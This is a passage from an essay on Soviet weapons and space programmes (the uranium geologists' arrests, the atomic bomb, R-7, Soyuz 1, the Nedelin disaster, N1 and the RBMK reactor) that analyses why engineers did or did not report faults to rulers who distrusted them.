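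In 1947 A. F. Shestakova, a *Pravda* correspondent, was going through discarded rock collections behind a museum in the Siberian town of Minusinsk when she found a piece labelled as limestone from an exhausted copper mine. She sent it to a mineralogist in Moscow, who found that it contained 1.5 per cent uranium. She wrote to Beria and Stalin, and amateur prospectors complained that professional geologists ignored their finds. The leadership came to suspect that the geologists were hiding ore.

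On 30 March 1949 the Politburo, the Party's highest body, heard a report on the matter from Shestakova and a senior Party official. It set up a commission under Beria and gave it ten days to deal with the Ministry of Geology. The police arrested several leading geologists the next day and many more that spring. During those ten days, the Secretariat was deciding to postpone the physics conference. The minister of geology had a heart attack after a conversation with Stalin and lost his job. Interrogators put physical and psychological pressure on the prisoners, and by October 1950 almost all of them had signed confessions.

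A special board of the Ministry of State Security then sentenced them in their absence to between 10 and 25 years in labour camps. The charges included incorrectly assessing and deliberately concealing mineral deposits, sabotage and espionage. Six of the arrested specialists died, three of them before any verdict. In the spring of 1954 the authorities annulled the sentences for lack of evidence.

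At least two of the dead had told the government things it did not want to hear. Yakov Edelstein, who had worked around Minusinsk for some twenty years, maintained that Siberia could not have any uranium. He was wrong, because miners were already extracting it in the Krasnoyarsk region in 1948. Iosif Grigoriev, chief geologist of the ministry's uranium directorate, opposed starting large operations at sites that geologists had not explored properly. His objection was ordinary professional caution, and as close to an honest engineering report as anything in the case. The state accused him of concealing rich deposits in the Altai mountains and obstructing their development, and he died in 1949, before any verdict.

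But an honest negative finding was only one of several things that could make a geologist a suspect. The ministry and the atomic administration disagreed about how quickly to open mines. The campaign against cosmopolitans had already put several geologists before "courts of honour", in which institutions tried their own staff for disloyalty. The government had also spent a great deal on prospecting and found little, and it was easier to blame saboteurs than a lack of ore.

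Geologists were in an especially bad position, because they could not prove that there was no ore under Siberia, and one rock from a museum could seem to prove them liars. Optimists had an easier time. In January 1949 officials announced a new uranium province on the Taimyr peninsula before geologists had fully confirmed its reserves, although Beria had asked for that confirmation first. Mineralogists who re-examined Shestakova's rock in the 2000s found uranium minerals but suggested that it came from known deposits in Central Asia, so the museum's label may have been wrong.

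This case seriously weakens the Soviet bomb as a counterexample. Stalin needed uranium more than almost anything else in those years, so a report that there was none looked like treason. Most of the geologists worked for an ordinary ministry and not for Beria's atomic administration, so one could argue that the counterexample still holds. But that argument shrinks the protected group from the people the bomb depended on to the people Beria considered his own. Beria himself chaired the commission on the geologists in the same year that he was shielding his physicists.

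### The list of punishments

Five months after the first arrests, the bomb worked, and a secret decree honoured the project's leaders. PBS's *Russian Politicians, Officials and Administrators* repeats a well-known story that Beria based each award on the punishment the recipient would have faced if the bomb had failed. In the story, those he would have had shot became Heroes of Socialist Labour, and those who would have received the longest prison terms got the lesser Order of Lenin.

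Holloway tells the Atomic Heritage Foundation a more elaborate version, which he does not think is true. In it, Beria wrote a list of punishments before the test, and when the bomb exploded he crossed out "Execution" and wrote in the medal. Holloway says that the story later went round among Soviet scientists and that nobody has ever found such a list. He values the story because it shows how the scientists saw their own position, and he thinks they "could have suffered pretty badly" if they had failed.

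This rumour is weaker evidence of fear than a letter or diary from the summer of 1949 would be. Scientists repeated it after the danger had passed, and it flattered anyone with a medal, since a higher award implied that he had faced a greater risk. But people do not usually invent such a story about an employer they trust, and Beria's record made it plausible.

Even if the list had existed, it might not have silenced engineers. Suppose an engineer suspects a fault. If he reports it, he suffers a penalty r, such as a reprimand or a note in his police file. If he says nothing, there is a probability p that the fault ruins the test and he suffers a punishment F. He should report the fault whenever r is less than p × F. If r is 20 and F is 1,000 on the same scale, he should report any fault with more than a 2 per cent chance of ruining the test. A heavy punishment for failure can therefore lead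 engineers to report faults when the test has a fixed date.

If officials treat the report itself as sabotage, r rises towards F and silence becomes the better choice. The calculation also changes if nobody knows how to repair the fault, because reporting it no longer saves the engineer from a failed test. Grigoriev was in roughly this position, since his superiors treated his caution as a crime and no upcoming test could have shown he was right.

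### Skilled prisoners

Most of the geologists convicted of concealing uranium went on looking for it as prisoners. The police put them to work in *sharashkas*, research and design bureaus inside the prison system, in Krasnoyarsk, Kolyma and other places. Two women among the convicted, O. K. Poletaeva and E. D. Tomashpolskaya, did not get even this work and served their terms at ordinary camp labour.

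The police had used such prison bureaus, called sharashkas, since about 1930. Inmates did technical work under guard and got better food than prisoners in the camps. The bureaus' best-known products were aircraft. The police arrested Andrei Tupolev, the country's foremost bomber designer, in October 1937. He led the design of the Tu-2 bomber as a prisoner, and the police released him in 1941.

In 1938 Korolev was working on rockets at a military research institute in Moscow. The police had already arrested the engine designer Valentin Glushko, along with the institute's director and chief engineer, who were both shot that January. In June they arrested Korolev as a saboteur. A court sentenced him to ten years, and he spent part of 1939 at a gold mine in Kolyma, in the far north-east, where many prisoners died. The authorities brought him back to Moscow, reduced his sentence to eight years,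 and in 1940 sent him to work in Tupolev's bureau. He later moved to a prison bureau in Kazan, where he worked on rocket engines with Glushko until his release in 1944. A court did not clear his name until 1957, the year Sputnik was launched.

Korolev's arrest is weak evidence against the argument from need, because in 1938 Stalin did not believe that he needed rockets. Tupolev's arrest is stronger evidence, because the country was rearming and plainly needed bombers, yet the police arrested its best bomber designer. Because the state needed him, he was not shot like the men who had run Korolev's institute, but he had to work as a prisoner in a guarded office.

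Kapitsa had met the same arrangement when he tried to rescue the theorist Lev Landau, whom the police arrested in April 1938. He wrote to Stalin that day about the loss to Soviet science and got no answer. A year later he told Vyacheslav Molotov, the head of the government, that he had discovered strange behaviour in liquid helium and needed Landau to explain it. He asked Molotov to speed up the case and also to let Landau do science in prison, which he evidently thought likelier than release. The argument from need worked, and the police let Landau go after Kapitsa vouched for him in a letter to Beria. Both men later won Nobel Prizes for work on helium.

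A ruler can imprison engineers instead of protecting them, and he still gets their skill while giving up almost nothing. It is less clear whether he also gets honest reports. A prisoner who hoped for release had good reason to make sure that the aircraft flew. But he had already been convicted of sabotage, and a report that his own wing design was too weak could easily have looked like further sabotage.

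### Who was safe

The bomb's designers, at the top of the project, were fairly safe. Reed and Kramish, in *Trinity at Dubna*, compare the Soviet nuclear world to a feudal society and call the designers its nobility, who lived well and received full honours. Holloway says scientists could even decline to join the project, as long as they did not object in public. Andrei Sakharov refused more than once before he was drawn into work on the hydrogen bomb.

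Khariton was the most striking case. He was Jewish and had a doctorate from Cambridge, Lenin had exiled his father, and his mother lived in Jerusalem. Any of these facts could have ruined another man in 1949. At a banquet in the late 1940s, he sat beside one of "Beria's representatives", the secret policemen who watched over each nuclear plant. The man said he received a great many letters about Khariton, then added, "But don't worry. I don't believe any of them."

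This was friendly, but it was also a reminder that somebody kept the letters. Nobody had told Khariton that he had a right to make mistakes. He was safe because a policeman had decided not to believe the letters, and the policeman could do that as long as Beria was satisfied with the work.

People lower in the project had less protection. Siddiqi notes that persecution reached several generations of mid-level scientists and engineers. The prisoners who mined uranium and built the secret towns had the least protection. Zhores Medvedev, a dissident Soviet scientist, describes them in *The Slaves Who Built the Soviet Atomic Bomb*, published in The Moscow Times. He writes of millions of prisoners, which is hard to reconcile with the official total for the whole project in 1951. He also quotes Sakharov's recollection that prisoners at Arzamas-16 lived in barracks beside the laboratories and went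 to work under guard. When their sentences ended, the authorities sent them into permanent exile in Magadan, in the far north-east, because they knew where the installation was. A review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books quotes his finding that very few of the prisoners in the uranium mines were ever freed. Prisoners who could be exiled for knowing where an installation was had little reason to report faults in its construction.

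Rank alone did not protect people. Their safety also depended on what they reported and who delivered the message. A leading designer could admit a delay or a technical difficulty, especially if he had a plan to deal with it and Beria told Stalin. Despite his rank, Kapitsa lost his career for nine years for telling Stalin that Beria was unfit to run the project. People who reported that the uranium was not there, or that a site was not ready to mine, could be arrested on a charge of sabotage.

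None of this looks like a rule, which would have covered Grigoriev as well as Khariton and which people could have relied on before they spoke. Yet the leading designers' safety depended on more than Stalin's whim, because it continued after his death. His successors arrested Beria in the summer of 1953 and shot him in December, but Kurchatov and Khariton kept their posts, and the first hydrogen device went off on schedule in August. The new leaders needed the designers for the same reason Stalin had. The designers' protection came from their reputation for being useful, which each new leader could check for himself.

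## How rulers checked reports they did not trust

People can also report accurately because they expect to be caught if they lie. On this explanation, Stalin and Khrushchev could get accurate reports without tolerating bad news, as long as they had independent checks, meaning sources of information about a system that did not rely on its builders' word. An engineer who expected a spy, a rival or a test to expose a false report would send a true one, however much he feared his superiors.

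If rulers relied on checks, engineers should have been more honest about faults that a check could catch than about faults that only they could find. If rulers instead protected honest reporters, as the argument from need holds, engineers should have reported both kinds. The Soviet bomb and missile programmes had at least seven checks.

| Check | Who reported to whom | False report it could catch |
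|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Agents abroad to Beria's intelligence service, which showed Kurchatov their material | A wrong measurement, or a claim that something the Americans had done was impossible |
| Second team | Reviewing physicists to Kurchatov | A mistaken calculation or an over-optimistic design |
| Police representatives | A secret policeman in each nuclear plant to Beria | A hidden stoppage, accident or delay |
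| Military inspectors | Officers in the factories to the defence ministry | A claim that a faulty part met its specification |
| Rival design bureaus | Competing chief designers to their own ministries | An exaggerated claim for one design |
| State commissions | Officials, officers and designers jointly to the Party leadership | A claim that a missile was ready, or a false account of a launch |
| The test | Instruments and eyewitnesses to whoever attended | A claim that a device worked |

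### Spies and second opinions

Soviet spies supplied the results of foreign physicists working on the same problem. In the autumn of 1941, an agent in London passed on the report of the MAUD committee, a group of British physicists who had concluded that a bomb would need 25 pounds (about 11 kilograms) of enriched uranium. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation interview, Holloway describes an unpublished paper from about the same time in which Khariton and the theorist Yakov Zel'dovich arrived at 10 kilograms. Both calculations drew on a 1939 article by the physicist Rudolf Peierls, so a mistake in his method could have appeared in both answers.

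Beria distrusted the spies as well as the scientists. According to Carnegie Quarterly, an intelligence officer later wrote that Beria suspected the enemy of luring the Soviet Union into spending heavily on work with no future. He therefore needed physicists to check the spies' reports. Kurchatov saw the MAUD report in late 1942 and concluded that very good physicists had written it and that a bomb was more feasible than he and his colleagues had thought. When Fuchs described the plutonium bomb in June 1945, Khariton's group could not be sure he was reliable, so they checked everything themselves, according to a review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books.

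The weakness of this arrangement was that Kurchatov both ran the project and assessed the foreign material that Beria might use to check it, so he could have fitted his own reports to what the spies had found. Most of his staff could not do this, because he was not allowed to tell them about the espionage. He suggested promising ideas in seminars and left them to work out the answers, and many believed that another Soviet group was studying the same problem. If staff who had never seen an American figure arrived at the same one, Kurchatov had good reason to trust their work. For example, he knew from Fuchs how often plutonium atoms split spontaneously before any Soviet physicist had plutonium to measure. Once the reactors produced some, he could compare Soviet measurements with Fuchs's figure.

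Espionage was of little use for the hydrogen bomb. Fuchs had attended one meeting on it before he left Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, and the ideas he passed on were misleading. Kurchatov instead asked a second team, under Igor Tamm, to check the calculations for a design by Zel'dovich's group. Tamm, helped by students including Andrei Sakharov and Vitalii Ginzburg, concluded that the design would not work. Sakharov then proposed a different one, Ginzburg improved it, and both groups worked on it. The project tested it in August 1953, and it exploded with the force of 400,000 tonnes of TNT.

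A second team can find honest mistakes. No threat of punishment would have made Zel'dovich report his, because he did not know about them. The episode also gives some support to the argument from need. Tamm's group told Kurchatov that a priority weapon would fail, and neither they nor Zel'dovich's group lost their place in the project. But the design was still on paper and easy to change, and Kurchatov could follow the physics himself.

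The police representatives in the plants were a cruder check. They acted as a kind of deputy director and could notice that a reactor had stopped or that a manager had missed a date, but probably few of them could tell whether a neutron measurement was right. They also collected denunciations, which were easy to write whether they were true or false. Khariton's neighbour at the banquet dealt with this by believing none of the letters about Khariton, so he would presumably have ignored one that described a real fault in the bomb.

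### Inspectors, rivals and commissions

The armed forces posted their own officers in arms factories to accept or reject the products. These officers answered to the military rather than the factory director, so they had less reason to pass a bad valve to meet his monthly target. They could check a part against its specification, but it could meet the specification and still fail if the designer had specified the wrong thing.

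The military also put a sceptic in charge of the new launch site in Kazakhstan. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who oversaw missiles for the armed forces, chose General Aleksei Nesterenko, although Nesterenko had once written to Beria criticising the early missile programme. *Challenge to Apollo*, Siddiqi's history of the Soviet space programme, suggests that Nedelin may have wanted a commander who would stand up to Korolev.

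Before the government committed itself to the R-7, it asked outsiders to review the design because it feared an enormous waste of money. Korolev's bureau finished the fifteen-volume draft plan in July 1954, and it went to an "Expert Commission" of scientists, engineers and officers under the mathematician Mstislav Keldysh. One member, the aircraft designer Semyon Lavochkin, had strong reason to point out any serious weakness, because his own bureau had just received orders to develop an intercontinental cruise missile. The commission's very favourable verdict is therefore some evidence that the plan was sound. However, the commission was not wholly independent, since engineers from Keldysh's institute had moved to Korolev's bureau to work on the R-7's steering thrusters. The Council of Ministers approved the plan in November.

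Competition of this kind is expensive, and the competitors would like to end it. In 1965, when the Soviet Union had two separate projects for sending people to the Moon, Korolev proposed a single plan that put his N-1 rocket first. Siddiqi judges, in the second part of his history published by NASA, that Korolev had a reasonable case but also wanted to keep his monopoly on human spaceflight. A leader who accepted such advice would save money but lose the people best placed to tell him what was wrong with the N-1.

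### Tests that Beria watched

In December 1946 Kurchatov started F-1, the Soviet Union's first nuclear reactor, a small experimental one in Moscow. Beria came to see it run. According to PBS, when a galvanometer, which measures electric current, went off its scale, he asked, "Is that all?" He wanted to go up to the reactor, and became more suspicious when Kurchatov told him it was too dangerous. Kurchatov was telling the truth, but he could have given the same answer to hide a fake reactor.

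Holloway tells a similar story about the plant that made plutonium metal. Beria asked the physicist Anatoly Alexandrov how he knew that the metal in front of him was plutonium. Alexandrov told him to feel how warm it was. Beria replied that someone could have heated it, so Alexandrov invited him to stay all night and see that it did not cool down, but Beria walked off. It was a good test because plutonium produces heat through radioactive decay, while ordinary heated metal would have been cold by morning.

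The explosion of 29 August 1949 was harder to fake, but Beria wanted a second opinion. In 1946 the United States had invited two Soviet observers to watch atomic bomb tests on naval ships in the Pacific. One of them, the physicist Mikhail Meshcheryakov, also watched the Soviet explosion from some kilometres away. Soon afterwards, Beria drove over from his command bunker and asked him whether it had looked like the one in 1946. Holloway comments that "you don't ask that if you trust your scientists". Meshcheryakov was a Soviet physicist too, but the bomb's designers had no control over what he had seen in the Pacific.

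These stories fit the rival explanation well. Beria behaved as if he expected his experts to deceive him, although he often could not carry out the checks he wanted. His scientists still had reason to be honest about whether the bomb would explode, because they knew when they would have to test it in front of him.

They had less reason to be honest about anything the test would not show. Holloway (2004) reviews *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* by Arkadii Kruglov, who spent many years in the industry. Kruglov found that the hurry for results harmed the environment and led managers to neglect workers' health and safety. A plant could poison its workers and still deliver plutonium on time, and a successful test would satisfy Beria.

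### The R-7 failures of 1957

Korolev's missile failed several times within a few months, in ways the leadership could see. In April 1957 Korolev and Vasilii Riabikov, the programme's industrial manager, reported on preparations for its first launch (Riabikov and Korolev, 1957). Siddiqi explains in *Documenting the Soviet ICBM Program* that they addressed the letter to Khrushchev. The missile took off on 15 May. The next day, Riabikov, Nedelin and colleagues (1957) sent the Party's Central Committee a telegram, *Report of V. M. Riabikov, M. I. Nedelin, K. N. Rudnev*, describing what had gone wrong.

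They wrote that the missile had kept close to its planned path for 70 seconds before faults developed on board, and that an automatic emergency system had shut down the engines at 103 seconds. Searchers had found two of its five parts about 300 kilometres away. The team still had to study about 20 kilometres of film from the recording instruments before it could give a cause or decide on another launch.

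This is an honest engineering report. Its signatories admitted the failure within a day and did not pretend to know the cause. But they would have found it hard to lie. Riabikov signed for industry and Nedelin for the armed forces, alongside Korolev and the defence-industry official Konstantin Rudnev, so none of them could send their superiors a more flattering version without the others knowing. The staff of the range had watched the launch, and search parties were collecting the wreckage. Anyone who lied about the flight would also have had to falsify the film.

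RussianSpaceWeb's *The R-7 intercontinental ballistic missile* gives the dates of the later attempts.

- On 10–11 June, the team tried three times to launch a second missile, and it never left the ground.
- On 12 July, a third missile broke up after 33 seconds and fell a few kilometres from the pad.
- On 21 August, a fourth flew the full distance to the Kamchatka peninsula in the far east, but its warhead disintegrated about 10 kilometres above the ground.

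The causes are less certain than the dates because they come from popular accounts written much later. Solar Daily attributes the May failure to a burst fuel pipe and the July failure to a short circuit in a device that controlled the missile's rotation. It blames the June failure on defective engines, but according to Astronautix's *Chronology*, someone had installed a nitrogen valve backwards. Both explanations may be right if the valve stopped the engines from working. Since the June missile stayed on the pad, engineers could take it apart and find the valve without anyone having to confess to the mistake.

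Korolev kept his position throughout, which suggests that Khrushchev's government tolerated failures in testing. This is weaker evidence of how the government would have treated faults he could have hidden, because everyone at the range knew about these failures.

The August flight also shows that whether a missile passes a test depends on what the test requires. On 27 August the Soviet news agency announced that the country had built an intercontinental missile, but the warhead broke up again in September, and none reached its target area intact until 29 March 1958. A satellite did not have to survive reentry, so Korolev could launch Sputnik in October on a missile that could not yet deliver a bomb.

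### When an engineer gains by reporting

The choice between reporting a fault and risking a failed test can be extended to any kind of check. This is an illustration, and the numbers do not come from Soviet records. Reporting again costs the engineer a penalty r. Let p now be the probability that someone exposes his concealment while he is still answerable for it, and L the penalty he then suffers. The expected cost of concealment is p × L, so he reports the fault when

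r < pL.

Suppose r is 2 and L is 10. If p is 0.9, because a test next month will almost certainly reveal the fault, his expected loss from silence is 9, so he reports it. If p is 0.05, the expected loss is only 0.5, and he says nothing. He reports the fault only when p is above 0.2. The same man can therefore report a pump that will fail on the test stand but not a weld that may crack in ten years, when somebody else will be running the plant.

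Several weak checks can be enough when one is not. If a single check has a 10 per cent chance of exposing him, the expected penalty for silence is 1, which is too low to make him report the fault. Five such checks have a combined chance of about 41 per cent if they are independent, which raises the expected penalty to 4.1, and he reports it. But if all five inspectors rely on the same falsified records, their checks are no more effective than one.

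A ruler could also raise L. With p at 0.05, any L above 40 would make this engineer report. But the required penalty grows as exposure becomes less likely, and no penalty works if exposure is impossible. At a p of 0.001, L would have to exceed 2,000, and even a dictator can threaten nothing worse than death and reprisals against the engineer's family.

Heavy penalties can also reduce p. Suppose the ruler raises the penalty L from 10 to 50 and also punishes inspectors for faults they missed. Inspectors who later discover a fault they missed now have a strong reason to help hide it. If p falls from 0.3 to 0.03 as a result, the expected penalty for concealment falls from 3 to 1.5, and an engineer who used to report the fault will now keep quiet.

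The ruler must also exempt those who gave warning from the threatened punishment. If he shoots everyone after a failed test, including the engineer who predicted the failure, a warning about a fault that nobody can repair only adds r to the engineer's punishment.

Lowering r avoids these problems. If r is 0.4 instead of 2, the engineer will report even when p is only 0.05 and L is still 10. The argument from need predicts that a sensible ruler will lower r. Soviet leaders did this to some extent for their best designers, but they put more effort into raising p and L. That would explain why they had good information on whether a bomb exploded and poor information on things nobody could easily test, such as how much uranium lay under Siberia.

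### Where the checks ran out

The builders of the R-7 had no working foreign missile to compare it with. The Americans first tried to fly their intercontinental missile, the Atlas, in June 1957, but its fuel system failed and they had to destroy it in the air. Until the R-7 flew, a leader who wanted to know whether Korolev's design was sound had to rely on Soviet experts.

Those experts sometimes kept quiet together. *Challenge to Apollo* describes how a commission chose Kazakhstan as the site of the launch range in 1954. The missile needed radio stations on both sides of its path, which ruled out the other two candidates. By the time the commission decided, two designers had found a way to do without stations on both sides, and one of them, Mikhail Ryazanskiy, was a member of the commission. But its members were apparently too afraid of the defence minister, Georgii Zhukov, to tell him that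 the reason for choosing Kazakhstan no longer applied. The site worked well enough that no test would have revealed what they had kept from him. They kept quiet after Stalin and Beria were both dead, and on one of the most important military projects in the country.

An inspector can also want the same thing as the people he inspects. In 1960 the designer Mikhail Yangel was preparing a new missile, the R-16. Nedelin, who by then commanded the missile forces, should have been the person most likely to refuse a bad weapon, but he and Yangel both hoped to present Khrushchev with a successful launch for the anniversary of the revolution on 7 November, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster*. Yangel sent the first missile to the range that September with many technical problems unsolved. It exploded on the pad in October, killing Nedelin and many others.

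Even when experts disagree openly, the ruler may not know whom to believe. Valentin Glushko, the leading Soviet engine designer, thought small thrusters could not steer the R-7. Korolev's deputy, Vasilii Mishin, had another group build them, and they worked flawlessly. A similar dispute arose over the launch pad in 1955. Its designer, Vladimir Barmin, wanted counterweights to swing the supporting arms away from the rising missile. A review commission preferred hydraulics, and so did Korolev, who gave in only after telling Barmin, "you will be liable with your life." Barmin's arms were still working forty years later. A minister who followed the most eminent expert in the first case, or the majority in the second, would have chosen wrongly. Making an expert answer for his advice with his life shows how confident he is, but he may still be wrong.

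In these two cases the engineers could build the thing and see whether it worked. That was much harder with the N-1, where Korolev and Glushko disagreed about the fuel for an entire Moon rocket. *Fighting Each Other* (Siddiqi, 2014) finds that journalists, historians and participants repeatedly cited the clash between the two men to explain the project's failure. Khrushchev could have heard honest arguments from both men and still not known which of them was right.

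## Warnings about deadlines and hidden faults: Soviet spacecraft and reactors

### Three kinds of bad news

The officials who reported the first R-7 launch had to tell Moscow that the missile did not work. Soviet leaders took reports of failure fairly calmly. They responded much worse when engineers said that a machine would not be ready by the date their superiors wanted, or that a machine already in use had a dangerous fault even though it seemed to work.

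A failure report describes something that has already happened, usually in front of witnesses. Rejecting it does not fix the missile, and the superior needs it to know what to repair. A request for delay warns of a failure that may never happen. The superior will certainly miss his date if he grants it, and if he refuses and the launch goes well, the engineer looks timid. Stalin did put up with delays to the atomic bomb, but he had little choice because nobody could explode a plutonium bomb before there was enough plutonium, whereas a crew can launch a spacecraft before it is ready.

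Engineers find it even harder to warn about a latent fault, a defect that appears only under rare conditions. Every day the machine runs well seems to prove the engineer wrong. He also has little reason to speak under the condition r < pL, because p, the chance of exposure, is small.

### Soyuz 1

After Korolev's death in 1966, his deputy Mishin took over the design bureau and its new spacecraft, Soyuz, which was years behind schedule. On its first crewed mission, one cosmonaut was to launch alone and three were to follow the next day in a second ship. The two ships would dock, and two of the three would spacewalk to the first ship and return in it. Soviet engineers had never docked two spacecraft. In *Fifty years later*, published in The Space Review, Siddiqi reconstructs what happened from diaries, memoirs and flight transcripts.

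The bureau first tried to fly Soyuz three times without a crew.

- In November 1966, the first ship could not point itself correctly for reentry and did not survive.
- In December, an aborted launch ended in an explosion that destroyed the pad.
- In February 1967, the third ship came down in a lake and sank, with a hole in its heat shield.

Everyone in the programme knew about these failures, and the cautious response would have been a fourth uncrewed flight. But no Soviet cosmonaut had flown for two years, and in that time the United States had flown ten Gemini missions. May Day and a summit of Soviet-bloc leaders in Czechoslovakia were also approaching. According to RussianSpaceWeb's *Soyuz-1 flight planning*, a success would have given Leonid Brezhnev, Khrushchev's successor, something to be proud of at the summit.

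Mishin asked the developers of each system whether it was ready for a crew, and most of them said yes. Ivan Prudnikov, a department head in Mishin's own bureau, objected that they had not tested the improved heat shield enough. RussianSpaceWeb dates the crucial meeting to about 14 February and describes him as apparently the lone dissenter. Siddiqi names two more people who objected at other stages, General Aleksandr Mrykin of the programme's main research institute and General Anatolii Kirillov, a deputy head of the launch site. Majorities overruled all three. Siddiqi's source for the readiness discussions is the bureau's official history, which was published late, in 1996, but the bureau had no obvious reason to invent a dissenter.

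On 25 March, Mishin and four other officials reported to Leonid Smirnov, head of the commission that managed the defence industry. Smirnov asked whether the equipment would work smoothly. General Nikolai Kamanin, who was in charge of cosmonaut training, answered that they had full confidence in the flight. He said some cosmonauts had once had doubts, but the bureau had reinforced the base of the ship and Mishin had repeatedly vouched for it. "We believe Mishin," he added. On the heat shield, Kamanin was only repeating the opinion of Mishin, the chief designer, though Smirnov may have taken it for a second opinion. Earlier that month, Kamanin had told Warsaw Radio that haste had killed the three American astronauts of Apollo 1 in January, and that the Soviet Union was in no such hurry.

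The State Commission, the body responsible for the flight, met at the launch site on 14 April. According to The Space Review, technical heads reported at least 101 anomalies in the two ships, in systems including telemetry, communications and orientation. The number alone does not prove that the ships were unsafe, because an anomaly can be a trivial deviation in a reading. The commission decided to begin fuelling. Later that day Mishin telephoned Brezhnev and Dmitrii Ustinov, the Party secretary who oversaw the space programme, and Ustinov expressed some anxiety. Siddiqi cites Mishin's published diaries for the calls. The calls show that the country's leaders could speak directly to the chief designer nine days before the launch, but not whether he told them about the anomalies.

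The next day, Kamanin wrote in his diary that he was "not fully confident" the whole programme would succeed, although he saw no strong enough grounds to object. He suggested that he might just be missing Korolev's optimism. The entry is the best evidence of private doubt, because he wrote it before anyone knew how the flight would end. Three weeks earlier he had told Smirnov the opposite. He may have changed his mind after hearing about the anomalies, or he may have given Smirnov the answer expected of him. His wording also shows that he thought the programme needed strong grounds to stop the launch, even though Mishin should have had to justify going ahead after three failed test flights. On 20 April all the chief designers and their deputies confirmed that everything would be ready on time.

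Vladimir Komarov took off on 23 April. One of his two solar panels failed to open, and a sensor the ship needed to orient itself had fogged up. Ground control cancelled the second launch and told him to come home. The next day his main parachute stuck in its container. The reserve parachute tangled with the small parachute meant to pull out the main one, and Komarov died when the capsule hit the ground at 144 kilometres per hour.

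The official inquiry found a probable cause that nobody, including the dissenters, had foreseen. When the lid of the parachute container came off high in the atmosphere, the pressure inside the container dropped, and the cabin air around it, still at sea-level pressure, squeezed its walls inwards and jammed the parachute. The Space Review explains that none of the three test flights could have revealed this. The first ship never used its parachute, the second never left the ground, and the third had a hole in its base that let the pressures even out. At least four drop tests had also failed to reveal the fault. The second Soyuz had the same parachute system, so if Komarov's solar panel and sensor had worked, all four cosmonauts would almost certainly have died.

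Prudnikov was therefore worried about the wrong part, but he was right that the ship needed more testing. Another uncrewed flight with a sound heat shield might well have crashed in the same way, with nobody on board. Delaying a crewed flight for more tests can protect the crew from faults that no engineer has thought of yet.

Leaders could not deny that the parachute had failed, but it was easier to be vague about why. Engineers privately passed around a different explanation, which Mishin's deputy Boris Chertok later published. According to it, the factory had baked the capsule's protective coating before the parachute compartments had their covers, and resin had left the inside of the container rough and sticky. Some of the factory's workers angrily denied this, and Mishin believed for years that someone had packed the parachute badly. Siddiqi thinks worries about job security helped keep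 the factory version out of the official findings. That version would have cleared Fedor Tkachev's institute, which made the parachutes, of blame for Komarov's death, but Tkachev lost his post in 1968 after two more failures in tests.

The Kremlin pressed for a launch, but people at several levels of the programme also wanted to fly, so those who asked for a delay had few allies. Mishin said in 1990 that his bureau had always been hurried from above, but he insisted that no one responsible for a system would have approved the flight without being certain of it. He was defending himself and his staff, but his notes from January 1967 do show Komarov pressing for crewed flights as soon as possible. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The First Fatal Spaceflight*, Kamanin was even pleased when uncrewed ships went wrong, because it showed that a spacecraft needed a pilot.

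### The 203 faults and the suppressed letter

*Starman*, a biography of Yuri Gagarin by Jamie Doran and Piers Bizony, gives a more dramatic version of the story. In this version, Gagarin, who was Komarov's backup, and a group of technicians found 203 faults in the ship. Gagarin listed them in a ten-page memo asking for a postponement and gave it to Venyamin Russayev, a friend in the KGB. The authorities suppressed the memo and demoted, dismissed or exiled everyone who had read it. Komarov refused to withdraw because Gagarin would have had to fly in his place, and he died cursing the people who had sent him up.

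Natalie Wolchover's *New Account of a Russian Cosmonaut's Death Rife with Errors* (2011) reports the historians' main objection, that all the new claims depend on Russayev, whom none of them had heard of. Robert Pearlman, who runs a website on space history, pointed out in SpaceNews that the flight transcripts show Komarov calm and do not include the tearful conversation he supposedly had with the Soviet premier. The antenna he would have needed during the final fall was in the lines of the main parachute, which never came out. One of the book's authors replied in SpaceNews that they had interviewed Russayev, and accepted that the book no doubt contained mistakes.

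Nobody has produced the memo or a second witness to it, though Gagarin may have had doubts about the ship, and a memo that the KGB destroyed would leave little trace. A similar story, that Ustinov threatened to strip Komarov of his medals and rank if he would not fly, is difficult to corroborate, according to RussianSpaceWeb. Kamanin's doubts and Mishin's telephone calls are much better documented, in their own diaries. The diaries also point to a different problem. Technical heads had already reported at least 101 faults in the ship at an official meeting, and the commission had decided to go ahead, so nobody needed to suppress a letter about them.

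### A fuelled missile and an untested rocket stage

Yangel's R-16 missile exploded on 24 October 1960 because its launch team was trying to meet a deadline. The crew had already filled it with corrosive propellants when faults appeared, including a leak. Draining the missile would have meant sending it away for an overhaul and probably missing the November anniversary. The launch commission, which Nedelin chaired, instead had men repair it on the pad with its tanks full. About half an hour before the planned launch, a faulty command started the second-stage engine, which burned through the tanks below it. Nedelin was sitting close to the missile to supervise the work. Estimates of the death toll range from under 80 to over 120.

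Brezhnev, then the Soviet head of state, led the inquiry. His commission identified the error in the control system and criticised the managers for allowing people to work around a fuelled missile. It punished nobody, and Brezhnev reportedly said that the guilty had already been punished. Inside the programme, then, it was fairly safe to be frank about the failure afterwards. But before the explosion, a request to drain the missile would have had to go to Nedelin, who shared Yangel's deadline. The government told the public that Nedelin had died in an air crash, and the Soviet press did not print the truth until 1989.

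Schedule and cost also limited testing of the N1, the Moon rocket whose fuel Korolev and Glushko had quarrelled over. The Soviet programme never built a stand big enough to fire the complete 30-engine first stage on the ground, because it would have been expensive and taken years. Korolev's deputy for testing, Leonid Voskresensky, argued for a stand and lost. NASA fired the complete first stage of its own Moon rocket, the Saturn V, on the ground before flying it. The N1's early engines could not be reused after firing, so engineers tested a sample from each batch and flew the rest untested.

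All four N1 launches, from February 1969 to November 1972, failed before the first stage finished firing, and the second destroyed its launch pad. These failures were as visible as the R-7's. A test stand could have revealed many of the same problems earlier and more cheaply, but managers would then have had to ask for a delay to fix them. Even with a stand, the Soviets might not have won the race to the Moon, because the programme was already late and the Americans landed in July 1969.

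### How an emergency shutdown could raise the power

Soviet engineers built the RBMK, the type of reactor that exploded at Chernobyl, to generate electricity. The fullest account of its hidden fault is *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), also known as INSAG-7, by safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It revises their 1986 report and appends the findings of a Soviet commission led by Nikolai Shteynberg.

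The core of an RBMK was a mass of graphite about 12 metres across and 7 metres high, with vertical channels for the uranium fuel and the water that cooled it. A chain reaction continues because neutrons from one split atom split others. Graphite slows the neutrons, which makes them more likely to split uranium, while water absorbs some of them. Operators controlled the reaction with rods that absorb neutrons strongly. Pulling rods out raised the power, and the emergency button sent them all in.

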